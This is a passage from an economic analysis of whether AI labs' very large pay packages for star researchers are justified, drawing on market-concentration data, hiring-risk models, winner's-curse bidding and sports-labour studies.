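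Economies of scale are one reason why a lead might last. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argued that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several. Training a model is expensive but running it is cheap, so the cost per customer falls as customers are added. A training cost of $10 billion comes to $100 per customer with 100 million customers and $10 with a billion. Vipra and Korinek also pointed to the advantages of being first and the scarcity of data, computing power and talent. They expected one or a few producers at the frontier, with intense competition behind them.

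The business market has since developed much as they expected. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 69% of what companies spent on using AI in 2026, up from 50% a year earlier, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*. For direct access to language models, their combined share rose from 88% to 95%, and Anthropic's alone rose from 40% to 55%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and its estimates draw on a survey of almost 400 American decision-makers, so small differences mean little, but the increase in concentration is large enough to take seriously.

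However, scale may be less of an advantage than it was in 2023. Menlo found that AI agents account for 80% of the text that models process on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Agents can work through long tasks with little supervision, and they use computing power for as long as they work. As more of a company's costs come from serving customers, spreading the cost of training over more customers matters less.

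Agrawal's other reason was feedback from users, which helps the most popular model improve. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* predicts that companies that run their own models may be able to train them continually on users' reactions, giving them a clear technical advantage over developers who release models for others to run. But feedback has not kept the leader ahead so far. Vipra and Korinek called OpenAI the clear market leader in mid-2023, when ChatGPT already had the most visitors. By September 2026, Anthropic had overtaken it in sales of model access to businesses, with 55% of spending to OpenAI's 31%.

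AI that improves AI could do more to make a lead permanent. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's share prospectus, concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI, and adds that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A prospectus has to interest investors as well as warn them, so it is better evidence of Anthropic's aims than of what will happen.

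Whether such a loop would lock in a lead depends on how fast others catch up. Suppose a lab's model is 2% better than its rival's and each model helps to build the next. If the advantage doubles with every generation, the lead is 64% after five generations. If the rival copies enough to halve it each time, the lead shrinks to less than a tenth of one percent. Faster AI research could lead to either outcome, because it also helps the follower. If the lead does grow, a researcher who helps a lab get slightly ahead early could be worth an extraordinary amount, while one who arrives after the lead is secure would add almost nothing to the chance of winning.

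### Changes of leader

Customers still switch quickly between the leading companies. Google's share of business spending on model access fell from 21% to 9% in a year, according to Menlo. In August 2026, spending data from the corporate card company Ramp suggested that OpenAI was recovering ground from Anthropic among American businesses (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*). Menlo's survey a few weeks later still put Anthropic well ahead. The two sources cover different customers and kinds of spending, so both may be right.

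The top-ranked model changes even faster than the best-selling company. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared public models on one scale of ability. Claude Fable 5 set a new high in June, Claude Fable 5.1 beat it around the start of September, and Claude Fable 5.2 was in front on 3 December. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 led a different index in late October with a score of 58. OpenAI's and Google's best models each scored 53.

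All four of those Claude models are Anthropic's, so a company can stay ahead even with a new model every few months, although snapshots like these can miss a rival that leads for a few weeks in between. But the company has to keep winning, because the best model in the world in June was well short of the best by December. The prize therefore looks more like a series of short-lived prizes than a single lasting one.

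### How soon others catch up

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how long a company can be the only seller of a given ability. Raschka measures the delay by taking an open model's score and finding the first day a public closed model reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

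Followers were already about this close in 2024 and 2025. By the same measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its 2024 release, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis likewise found that an open model from DeepSeek nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, scoring within 1.5 points of it on a scale of about 100.

Other tests give longer delays:

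- Epoch AI found an average of four months on its general index of ability between January and May 2026.
- For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.
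- *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a delay of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones.

The last result suggests that developers may tune open models to well-known tests. If so, the shorter estimates understate how far open models lag. Raschka notes that the true gap may also be larger because labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Even so, the longest of these estimates is under a year. The movement of staff between employers is one of several ways followers catch up.

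Open models' gains in ability have not yet brought them a larger share of sales. They handled 19% of American companies' AI usage by September 2026, up from 11% a year earlier, but their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. 岳 (2026) attributes the difference to price in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！*, a Chinese newspaper report on Menlo's findings. Open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens (the small pieces of text by which companies bill for AI), compared with about $0.70 for closed models.

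Customers therefore pay over five times as much on average for models that are only months ahead. Part of the difference may be for reliability or support, or for an American supplier, since 89% of spending on open models goes to Chinese ones. Another explanation, from Interconnects, is that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible while open models take over the older tasks at lower prices. If that is right, a lead of a few months can be very profitable for as long as the company keeps renewing it. Star researchers would then be valuable because the lead is temporary, although each contribution would earn money for less time.

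### Prices and profits

The leaders also compete on price. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic has taken a hard line on discounts for business customers who use up the tokens they bought, which has given OpenAI an opening to be more flexible. A company that can refuse discounts and still grow has some power over prices. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 on the index in Willison's report, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, and its makers have released it for other companies to run. That ought to make large price differences harder to maintain.

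So far even the leader's profits are small. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, more than 13 times as much as a year earlier, but it lost $693 million on its operations (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Its reported net loss of $80.7 billion is a poor measure of the business, because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge for notes that had risen in value. The company's preferred measure shows a profit of $1.6 billion, with a margin that rose from minus 13% in the first quarter to 19% in the second. But that measure leaves out stock pay, so it is a bad guide to whether stars are worth what they cost.

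There may still be a prize even if a company is losing money today, since a fast-growing company may sensibly spend all its income on the next model. But if it has to keep doing that forever to stay ahead, the spending is a permanent cost and V is smaller. Menlo's figure of $1.70 in revenue for every dollar spent on developing models can mislead, because it counts money that went to other software companies and leaves out the cost of running the models. The three leading labs received $122.7 billion of that revenue at an annual rate, or about $1.20 for every dollar the whole industry spent on development.

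These figures allow a rough check on the pay. If the three labs kept 20% of that revenue as profit, close to Anthropic's preferred margin, they would share about $25 billion a year. For a lab with P = 0.2 and r = 1, a hire who improves research by 0.1% would add about $4 million a year. A package of $100 million over four years costs $25 million a year. It would be worth paying only if the hire improved research by more than 0.6%, r were above 6, or the industry's profit were more than six times as large. Sales to consumers, which Menlo's total excludes, would add to that profit.

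Business spending on AI rose 5.4-fold in the year to September 2026. At that rate, if margins held, profit would grow sixfold and close the gap in little more than a year. But Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found that AI spending by Ramp's business customers rose only 1.65% in October, and at that monthly rate closing the gap would take more than nine years. One month of data from one company's customers is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, but a lab that offers $100 million today is betting heavily that growth won't slow for long.

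## How can hiring stars pay when most of the hires turn out to be wrong?

People who defend star pay usually accept that most of the hires will disappoint. They think hiring stars can still be profitable, both because one success could be worth many times what a failure costs and because an employer can keep the people who succeed and let the others go.

### The break-even hit rate

Let d be the rise in a lab's chance of winning when a hire succeeds. On average a hire is worth the hit rate times d times the prize, so a lab should hire if

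q · d · V > pay

Suppose again that V is $1 trillion, and that a successful hire raises the lab's chance of winning by half a percentage point. Each success is then worth $5 billion. With a hit rate of 5%, the average hire is worth $250 million, the size of Matt Deitke's reported package. If the pay is $100 million, the lab breaks even at a hit rate of 2%, so 49 hires out of 50 could achieve nothing.

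Half a percentage point is a lot for one person to add, though. By Tullock's formula, a lab with a 20% chance of winning would need about 3% more effective research to gain that much if r is 1. In a research staff of 1,000, that is the work of about 30 average members. If r is 3, the lab would need about 1% more, or the work of about ten average members.

The formula also treats a failed hire as harmless, which is optimistic for someone senior enough to choose the lab's experiments. If each failure wasted enough computing and colleagues' time to lower the lab's chance of winning by just 0.02 of a percentage point, it would cost $200 million. With 19 failures for every success, the average hire would then be worth $60 million instead of $250 million.

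### When one success is enough

If two stars would have found the same improvement, the lab benefits from it only once. Take the extreme case in which only the first success counts. The second hire adds something only if the first fails, which happens 95% of the time, and the third only if both of the others fail. The nth hire is therefore worth

$250 million × 0.95^(n−1)

The tenth hire is worth $158 million, the 18th about $105 million and the 19th just over $99 million. A lab that pays $100 million per hire should therefore stop at 18. Those 18 cost $1.8 billion and are worth $3.0 billion on average, but there is a 40% chance that none of them succeeds.

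The value falls like this only if the lab hires everyone at once. If it hired one star, waited for the result and hired the next only after a failure, each new hire would again be worth $250 million, and it would never pay for a star it did not need. But a lab in a race may not have time to wait. Meta did not wait. OODA Loop's *Here's What Mark Zuckerberg Is Offering Top AI Talent*, a summary of a WIRED report, mentions at least ten very large offers to OpenAI staff alone.

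Real research teams are less wasteful than the extreme case, because a lab can assign its stars to different problems. If their successes added up in full, the tenth hire would be worth as much as the first. Real teams probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

### Hires who fail together

A lab that chooses everyone for the same reason may be wrong about all of them. The calculation so far leaves out this risk because it treats each hire as an independent gamble.

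Suppose a lab hires only people with papers at prestigious conferences. There is a 25% chance that such papers are a good guide to what the lab needs, and then one hire in five succeeds. Otherwise the papers are no guide at all and every hire fails. The overall hit rate is still 5%, and the first hire is still worth $250 million. But the nth hire is now worth $250 million × 0.8^(n−1), which falls below $100 million at the sixth hire instead of the 19th. If the lab made 18 hires, it would now lose almost $600 million in total on average, whereas it gained $1.2 billion when their results were independent.

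Technology companies do rely heavily on conference papers when hiring. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) studied about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2020. The conference publishes reviewers' scores for both accepted and rejected papers, so the economists could compare authors whose papers had similar scores. Acceptance is partly luck for papers near the borderline, yet it raised an author's chance of moving to one of six large technology companies by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years.

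Miserocchi and colleagues found that acceptance at a conference raised students' and postdocs' chance of joining one of its sponsors within three years by 10 percentage points. Some of that effect may come from meeting the sponsors' recruiters there.

The luck in single decisions should mostly average out over many hires, but a difference between the work that conferences reward and the work that a lab needs won't. Rivals who use the same credential will make the same mistake. These were mostly people early in their careers, and a company offering $100 million has much more to go on. But it may put too much trust in another shared credential, such as having worked on a famous model, where outsiders can't easily tell one person's contribution from the team's.

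A lab can protect itself by hiring different kinds of people. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) tests a screening algorithm designed to do this. The algorithm ranks applicants by the most optimistic estimate of their quality, then updates its estimates based on how the selected applicants perform. If two applicants look equally good on average, it picks the one whose quality is less certain, because the result will improve its later choices. In the meantime, the method could select weaker people. It therefore suits junior hiring better than $100 million contracts, where learning from each hire would be very expensive.

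### Guesses that can justify almost any price

Nobody can measure d or V in advance, and reasonable people's estimates of both differ enormously. If a sceptic assumes a hit rate of 1%, a gain of 0.01 percentage points and a prize of $50 billion, a hire is worth $50,000. If an enthusiast assumes a hit rate of 20%, a gain of one percentage point and a prize of $10 trillion, the same hire is worth $20 billion, or 400,000 times as much. A company that has already decided to hire someone can easily choose numbers in between that justify the price.

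Experience will not settle the matter either. If a star raises a lab's chance of winning from 20% to 20.5%, the lab will still probably lose, and the loss will not show that the hire was a mistake. Detecting a change that small would take about 100,000 races with the star and as many without. The hit rate is easier to observe, but that evidence also builds up slowly. If the true rate is 5%, 18 failures in a row would not be surprising. The chance of an unbroken run of failures would fall below 5% only after 59 hires, at a cost of $5.9 billion.

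This makes it hard to tell sensible risk-taking from carelessness. *Sorting & Investing in Employees*, a chapter from a personnel economics textbook, points out that managers tend to be too cautious about risky candidates because they expect blame for bad hires, and suggests that companies might avoid punishing them for such mistakes. That is good advice if the managers' estimates are sound, but a company that forgives every failure will be slow to notice when they aren't.

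The formula is more useful for working out what a hire would have to achieve to justify a given price. With a 5% hit rate and a $1 trillion prize, a $250 million package requires a gain of half a percentage point. If the prize is only $50 billion, the same package requires a gain of ten points, which is hard to believe of anyone. People who know the research can at least debate whether a candidate could achieve the required gain.

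### Keeping the successes and dropping the failures

Even without a giant prize, an employer may do well to hire someone who will probably fail. The economist Edward Lazear explained why in *Hiring Risky Workers* (1998), using an idea from finance. An option to buy a share is worth more when the share's price varies more, because the option's owner can profit from a rise and ignore a fall. Similarly, an employer who hires someone of uncertain ability can keep a good worker for years and dismiss a bad one quickly. Good outcomes therefore last longer than bad ones, which gives the risky hire extra value, known as option value.

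Suppose a company needs someone for ten years. A safe worker produces $2 million a year and costs the same, so the company makes no profit. A risky worker also costs $2 million a year, but has a 10% chance of producing $15 million a year and otherwise produces nothing. The risky worker's average output is $1.5 million a year, so the company loses $0.5 million on average in the first year. After that year, the company knows whether the risky worker is productive, and if not, it replaces them with a safe worker.

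If the risky worker turns out to be a star and stays for $2 million a year, the company makes $13 million in each of the remaining nine years, or $117 million in all. A 10% chance of that is worth $11.7 million. After subtracting the first-year loss, the company gains an average of $11.2 million per risky hire, even though nine out of ten fail and the average risky worker is worse than the safe one.

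Lazear recognised that other companies could make the same calculation. They would compete for risky workers from the start, raising their pay until the last company willing to hire them no longer cared whether it got risky or safe workers. In the example, a company could pay a signing bonus of up to $11.2 million without losing money on average. His theory also predicts that growing industries will prefer young workers whose ability is uncertain, and will have high staff turnover. Burgess, Lane and Stevens (1998) tested the turnover prediction in *Hiring Risky Workers: Some Evidence*. They found that turnover was higher in growing industries, as predicted, but lower where workplaces were older, the opposite of what they had expected.

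### What happens when rivals notice

The $11.2 million gain depends on the star staying for $2 million a year. If rivals can see who the stars are and use them just as well, they will bid the star's pay up to $15 million. The company then makes nothing from the star after the first year and is left with its average loss of $0.5 million.

Lazear's argument therefore holds only if the first employer has some advantage over other companies, such as private information about who is good, or costs that make it hard for workers to move. Part of the uncertainty must also be about how well the worker suits that company. If people differ only in general ability, which is equally useful everywhere, finding a good one is worth nothing extra to the company that took the risk.

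A modest advantage over rivals can be enough. If the star would produce only $10 million a year elsewhere, rivals will bid no more than that. The company can then keep the star for $10 million a year, and its average gain is $4 million. Because the trial year cost so little, the company would break even paying the star about $14.4 million a year. A lab that pays $100 million for a star's trial year needs a much larger advantage if it relies on option value.

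AI labs have some advantages of this kind. A researcher may know a lab's code and colleagues well, and may do worse without them. Unvested stock also makes moving costly, although a rival can offer to replace it.

The race argument depends less on keeping the star cheaply than Lazear's model does. In Lazear's model, the lab expects its gain to come from many years of a star's good work, so it has to worry about the star's next pay rise. In a race, if a hire succeeds in the first year and raises the lab's chance of winning by half a point, the lab has gained $5 billion before any rival knows whom to bid for. It may lose some of that when the star leaves and takes the idea along.

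### What guaranteed pay does to the option

Being able to drop a failed hire is worth less to an employer that must keep paying them. In the ten-year example, each extra year of guaranteed pay lowers the company's average gain by $1.8 million, because nine hires in ten are failures who each cost $2 million a year. If the company guarantees all ten years, its average gain of $11.2 million becomes a loss of $5 million, even if it can keep a star at the original pay.

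Being slow to recognise a failure has exactly the same effect. If it takes three years to find out who is a star, the gain falls to $7.6 million. A company that expects to be slow to judge the work should therefore be especially careful about guarantees.

For the largest offers, the timing of the pay matters as much as the total. The table assumes a package of $250 million over four years, a success worth $5 billion, and a lab that recognises and dismisses a failure after one year.

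| How the lab pays the $250 million | Cost of a failure | Break-even hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal yearly instalments | $62.5 million | 1.3% |
| $100 million in the first year | $100 million | 2.1% |
| All guaranteed | $250 million | 5.0% |

Meta's largest reported offers, including Deitke's, resemble the middle row, and OODA Loop reports that the first year's stock vested immediately. Such terms make a failed hire more expensive and make it easier for a successful one to leave. They may still have been necessary to persuade people to join.

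### Tests in baseball and American football

Lazear's theory is hard to test in most jobs because nobody publishes records of how well each worker did and how much that varied. *The Upside Potential of Hiring Risky Workers* (Bollinger and Hotchkiss, 2003) tests the theory in American baseball, where such records exist. Baseball's reserve clause also ties players to one team early in their careers. They cannot negotiate their pay for the first three years, and for the next three they can take disputes to arbitration. After six years they can become free agents and negotiate with any team. If Lazear is right, teams should pay extra for unpredictable players while the reserve clause applies, and have less reason to do so afterwards.

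The economists used records from 1987 to 1993 for every position except pitcher, with 934 observations of tied players and 752 of players eligible for free agency. For each player they calculated career averages for hits, home runs, fielding and other skills, and how much the player's results varied between seasons. They estimated how the averages and the variation affected the next year's salary, allowing for age, experience and the team's finances.

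Tied players whose results varied one standard deviation more than average earned 7% more than equally good players with average variation. The premium was 8.6% for tied players whose team had never traded them. It also grew with experience, as Lazear predicted, because players who last several seasons tend to have long careers ahead of them. Among free agents, the estimated premium was less than half as large as among tied players and not statistically significant.

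This fits the theory, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The estimates for tied players and free agents are both so imprecise that the difference between them could be due to chance. Oyer and Schaefer (2010), in *Personnel Economics*, raise a more basic problem. In Lazear's model, risky workers earn more because companies compete for them, but the reserve clause prevented other teams from bidding for the tied players. The premium might instead come from the way arbitrators set salaries. An erratic player is also different from an unknown one, because a team gains nothing by waiting to learn about a player it already knows will have good and bad years.

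The premium was also small. Tied players earned about $331,000 on average, so 7% came to roughly $23,000. We can't infer the size of the premium in AI from this, since one success there might be worth billions, but it shows that an option on a worker's talent is not always worth much.

American football offers a closer comparison with choosing among unproven researchers. Teams take turns to pick players leaving college, hold them for a fixed period and can dismiss them at no cost. Oyer and Schaefer describe a study by Hendricks, DeBrock and Koenker, who treated players from less prominent colleges as riskier because they had faced weaker opponents. These players had better careers than players from famous colleges if they were picked early, but worse careers if they were picked late. Teams apparently used valuable early picks on riskier players only when they were exceptionally promising,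 and gambled on them with less valuable late picks. AI companies that offer $100 million are gambling on the equivalent of early picks.

### How well do employers recognise research talent?

It can take an employer a long time to find out which researchers are good, and its rivals may find out too. Wu (2023), in *Reveal or Conceal?*, examined both problems in the market for computer scientists. Wu matched the LinkedIn job histories of more than 40,000 people with doctorates from leading American departments to their conference papers and patent applications.

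The design relies on employers knowing something about their researchers that rivals can't see. Anyone can read a conference paper, but for about a quarter of papers by researchers in industry, the employer also applies for a patent on the same work at around the same time, and the US patent office normally keeps the application secret for 18 months. These papers are better on average, with 25% to 60% more citations than the others after three to five years. For the first 18 months, therefore, the employer has private evidence that the researcher is good.

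Rivals reacted quickly to the public evidence. Wu studied researchers working outside six top companies (Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Apple). Those with a new paper but no matching patent application were 27% more likely than similar colleagues without a new paper to change employer in the next year, and 51% more likely to join one of the six.

Researchers with a secret patent application moved less often than those with only a paper, but the difference was not statistically significant. Once the application was public, they were 13% more likely to move than colleagues without recent papers, and 35% more likely to join a top company. Private information seems to help an employer keep good people, as Lazear's condition requires, but the advantage from a secret patent application lasts only a year and a half.

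A secretive lab may keep its advantage for longer. Miserocchi and colleagues found that five years after researchers joined a top company, their output of AI papers had fallen by about 46% relative to researchers who took tenure-track university jobs. With fewer papers to judge these researchers by, rivals have a harder time deciding whom to hire away, which helps the lab that employs them.

Wu also estimated how employers' opinions of researchers change over time by modelling the careers of 12,829 people who finished their doctorates between 2000 and 2012. In the model, highly able people are those whose citations over ten years put them in roughly the top tenth. Employers could barely tell these people from the rest at the start of their careers. After ten years, employers had identified 40% of the highly able group with about 95% certainty and had almost ruled out three-quarters of the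 others. Wu inferred these opinions from job moves and publications, and citations are an imperfect measure of usefulness to a company. Still, a one-year trial is very short if employers need anything like ten years to recognise ability.

A lab that wants a cheap option on talent should hire young people, but it may then wait years to learn which of them are good. Established stars have already shown their ability publicly, so rival labs also know their value, and their pay reflects it. The main remaining uncertainty is whether they will do well at this lab and make another important discovery there.

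Employers can also gain by recognising talent they already have. In a later version of the study, Wu estimated that early-career computer scientists would produce 16% less innovation if employers learned nothing from public research records. About 70% of that loss would come from companies giving their existing staff the wrong work, and the rest from people working at the wrong company.

Companies may be too reluctant to try newcomers, according to Terviö's *Superstars and Mediocrities* (2009). In Terviö's model, a person's talent shows only on the job, and then everyone can see it. A company that hires a newcomer loses money if the newcomer fails, but has to pay the full market wage to keep one who succeeds. Newcomers would pay for the chance, but they can't afford to. Companies therefore bid too much for people with a known record, including mediocre ones, and known stars earn more than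 they would if more newcomers were hired. Terviö argues that high incomes in such professions may reflect this shortage of trials more than a shortage of talent.

*The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market* (Peeters, Szymanski and Terviö, 2022) found this pattern in four decades of football data. More than a fifth of clubs' experienced hires were worse than the average recent newcomer. About 40% were mediocre, meaning that clubs would have done better in the long run by hiring newcomers instead.

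Terviö expects the problem to be worst where talent is hard to judge at first and trying someone out is expensive. Both are true of frontier AI research. The $100 million needed to hire one star could instead hire 25 newcomers at $1 million a year each for four years. If the star has a 5% chance of success, each newcomer would need only a 0.2% chance for the group to do as well. But if every hire also needs $10 million a year in computing to show what they can do, the star would cost $140 million over four years. That would cover only three newcomers, and each would need a chance of about 1.7%.

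## Who keeps the gain when several companies bid for the same person?

Suppose a researcher is worth $250 million to a lab. If the lab hires them for $100 million, it gains $150 million. But if the researcher is worth just as much to a second lab, that lab could profitably offer $110 million. The first lab could then profitably offer $120 million, and neither has a reason to stop until the pay reaches $250 million. At that point the researcher gets the whole gain as rent, and the winning lab gains nothing, even if it was right about the race and the researcher.

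In open bidding, each lab drops out when the pay exceeds what the person is worth to it. The winner only has to outbid the last rival, so the price settles near the second-highest valuation. If one lab values a researcher at $250 million and the next at $180 million, the first pays about $180 million and keeps about $70 million. For an established star, this bidding happens before the work starts because rivals already know the star's record. The price therefore includes the successes everyone expects.

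In the earlier example of three labs of very different scale, the top lab would gain $1 billion more from the best researcher than from the second-best, while the middle lab would gain only $100 million more. Open bidding would stop at a premium of $100 million, and the top lab would keep the other $900 million. Autor's general rule for such models is that if one side of the market has a jump in quality, that side gets all the surplus from it. A lab far larger than the next one keeps most of what a star adds, but if several labs are equally large, a researcher far better than the next one takes most of it.

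When more labs bid, the winning lab usually keeps less of the gain. If each lab's valuation of the researcher is equally likely to be anything from $100 million to $300 million, the gap between the top two valuations averages $67 million with two labs, $33 million with five and $18 million with ten.

### What gives one lab a higher valuation

By Tullock's formula, with r at 1 and a $1 trillion prize, a researcher who improves a lab's research by 0.1% is worth $160 million to a lab with a 20% chance of winning and $90 million to a lab with a 10% chance. If those two labs bid, the stronger one pays about $90 million and keeps about $70 million of the gain. If both have a 20% chance, the price rises to $160 million and the winning bidder keeps nothing. A close race between evenly matched labs therefore justifies high bids but leaves the winning bidder with very little of the gain.

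A star researcher can be worth more to a lab with more computing power. If the star's judgement produces one extra useful result from every ten experiments, a lab that can run 20 at a time gets two extra results and a lab that can run ten gets one. The star can also be worth more to a lab with more users, because a 1% saving in the cost of serving them is worth twice as much to a lab that spends twice as much on it. A better team can also make the star worth more, if colleagues turn the star's ideas into working models faster than people elsewhere could.

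The lab keeps part of the gain in these cases because rivals can't match its computing, users or team. If a rival later builds equally large data centres, it can afford to bid more, and the star can ask for that much when the contract is renewed. A lab that expects a four-year gain from a one-year advantage will probably overpay.

### Why some researchers decline the highest offer

A lab can also keep part of the gain if the researcher prefers to work there. Suppose two labs both value a researcher at $250 million, and the researcher would accept $40 million less to join one of them. That lab can hire the researcher for about $210 million and keep about $40 million. It could also beat a rival willing to pay $280 million by offering just over $240 million.

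Some researchers do seem to have such preferences. Agrawal told MacLellan that some people who turned down very large offers believed their work could shape the future of civilisation and cared more about their company's mission. Jennifer Chatman, who studies organisational culture at Berkeley, said culture never makes up for poor pay, but competitive pay leaves people free to think about where they fit. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker AMD all said they would not match rivals' offers, and some said they hadn't needed to. Chief executives have an interest in telling their staff this, so their statements don't show how large a discount researchers will accept.

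Job moves suggest that the highest bidder does not always keep people. According to LinkedIn data that 宁明亮Seerning reports, Meta hired 778 research scientists in the year to August 2026 and lost 785. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150% over the same period. The figures rely on people's own profiles and keyword searches, so comparisons between companies are only rough.

Anthropic also attracted famous people, including the OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy and John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for his work at Google. But its shares had risen so much by then that it is hard to tell how much the mission drew them and how much the money did. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned staff that more and more people were joining for the money. Loyalty can also fade. Thinking Machines Lab, which Tulloch at first refused to leave for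 Meta, lost four co-founders within a year.

Equity is a more ordinary reason to refuse the highest offer. A researcher who holds $50 million in a start-up's shares and expects them to quadruple will value them at $200 million, and may turn down $150 million in cash. Equity makes the researcher cheaper to employ only if they are more optimistic about the shares than investors are. Shares that investors would buy for $50 million cost the existing shareholders $50 million, however much they rise later.

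Employees have had good reason to be hopeful about their shares. In October 2025, more than 600 OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, an average of about $11 million each, and 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million, 宁明亮Seerning reports. By June 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion (Wilson, 2026, *AI liquidity*). When Anthropic arranged a sale that spring, many employees preferred to keep their shares.

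Unvested shares also protect the current employer, because a rival may have to replace them. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* notes that Meta's offers included compensation for equity that recruits forfeited by leaving. If a researcher would forfeit $60 million in shares, a $150 million offer is worth only $90 million more than those shares, and the current employer can compete with a much smaller raise.

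### The winner's curse

Labs have to estimate what a researcher is worth, and the lab that overestimates the most is the most likely to win, a problem known as the winner's curse. Engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield described it in 1971 to explain why companies earned so little from drilling rights they had won at auction.

Suppose a researcher is worth exactly $50 million to each of five labs. The labs' estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million, so about a third of them miss by more than that. On average, the highest of the five estimates is about $73 million and the second-highest is about $60 million. If the labs don't correct for the winner's curse and each bids up to its own estimate, the price comes to about $60 million. The winner expects to gain about $13 million but loses about $10 million.

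The number of bidders matters a great deal:

| Labs bidding | Average highest estimate | Average price | Winner's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $61 million | $39 million | gains $11 million |
| 3 | $67 million | $50 million | breaks even |
| 5 | $73 million | $60 million | loses $10 million |
| 10 | $81 million | $70 million | loses $20 million |

With only two labs, the winner gains because the price depends on the lower estimate. The winner does much worse if it tries to end the bidding early with a single offer at its full estimate. With five labs, it would pay $73 million on average and lose $23 million.

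Real estimates are probably much less accurate than these, since nobody can measure how much one person changes a lab's chance of winning. If a typical estimate is three times too high or three times too low, the typical price with five bidders is about $86 million for the same researcher, who is worth $50 million. Anton Osika, who runs the AI software company Lovable, gave this kind of uncertainty as a reason not to raise his pay scales. He said he might pay more for the perfect engineer, but "I don't know who are the best people."

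A lab can protect itself by asking what the researcher would be worth if every other lab had made a lower estimate, then bidding less. If all five labs bid $10 million below their estimates, the average price falls to $50 million. But if only one lab bids this way, it will win less often and may look as if it is losing the competition for talent, while most stars go to labs that overpay.

The winner's curse applies only to the part of a researcher's value that is the same at every lab. A lab may be right to bid the most because it has the most computing power. It could also be right to do so because it has unusual faith in someone's ideas, but then it should ask why four well-informed rivals have less.

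An outside lab bidding for a researcher should worry most about the current employer, which has seen the person work. Suppose the researcher is equally likely to be worth $30 million, $50 million or $70 million, and only the current employer knows which. The outside lab offers the average, $50 million. The employer matches the offer if the researcher is worth $70 million and otherwise lets them go. The outside lab therefore hires only researchers worth $30 million or $50 million, and loses an average of $10 million on each.

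An employer that refuses to match any offer, as Amodei and Altman said they would, gives no such signal. Its rivals then have a better chance of hiring people who are worth the price, so they may bid for its staff more often.

### Paying too much for known but mediocre people

Companies can overpay even when they know exactly how good someone is. In Terviö's *Superstars and Mediocrities*, this happens because companies try out too few newcomers. A film star example in Autor's lecture slides shows how much this can raise pay.

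A film costs $4 million to make, and its quality equals its star's talent. An actor's talent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and nobody knows it until the first film reveals it to everyone. A career lasts up to 16 films. Newcomers would work for nothing, but they can't afford to pay for a first role.

The average newcomer has a talent of 50. Studios enter the market until a newcomer's film just covers its cost on average, which happens when each point of quality earns $80,000. A film with the best possible star then earns $8 million, and rival studios bid the star's pay up to the $4 million left after the film's cost. An actor with a talent of 60 likewise earns $800,000 a film for being slightly better than the average newcomer. Anyone above 50 can keep working, so newcomers star in only 12% of films, and the average quality is 72.

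Suppose newcomers can each pay $1.5 million for their first role. Trials become cheaper for studios, so they try more people, and competition lowers the value of each point of quality to $50,000. A proven actor now needs a talent of at least 80 to be worth hiring, so the actor with a talent of 60 no longer finds work. Newcomers star in 25% of films, and the average quality rises to 80. The best possible star is as talented as before but earns $1 million a film instead of $4 million, so in this example three-quarters of the top pay came from the shortage of trials.

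No studio in the first market is making a mistake, and one that tried more newcomers on its own would lose money. Terviö's problem is therefore harder to fix than the winner's curse, which a single careful lab can avoid.

AI labs fit the example only partly. Young researchers can show their talent at a university, at someone else's expense, and an employer may learn things about its staff that rivals can't see. *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (Lazarus, 2025) describes the company's spending on new talent while Meta was trying to hire away its established staff, so OpenAI evidently thinks newcomers can be worth the cost. But the computing needed for a large experiment costs far more than any newcomer could pay, so the shortage of trials is likely to be worst for the skills that labs value most.

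The loss in quality may be small. Peeters and colleagues estimated that replacing mediocre football managers with newcomers would raise average ability by only a tenth of a standard deviation. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Are coaches of top-tier football clubs actually mediocre?*, they think clubs still hire such managers because a club in danger of relegation wants certainty. A lab that is behind in a race needs the opposite, because a reliably average researcher won't help it come first.

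### How one offer raises other people's pay

Star pay also raises the pay of people who never receive such offers. In August 2025, the day before it released GPT-5, OpenAI announced a "special one-time award" for about a third of its staff. *OpenAI offers one-time payouts to retain key AI talent* (Gülen, 2025) reports that Altman attributed the award to "movement in the market" for AI talent. About 1,000 people would receive quarterly payments for two years. NDTV's *OpenAI Announces Quarterly Bonuses To 1,000 Employees Amid GPT-5 Rollout* reports that top researchers would get around $5 million and engineers hundreds of thousands of dollars.

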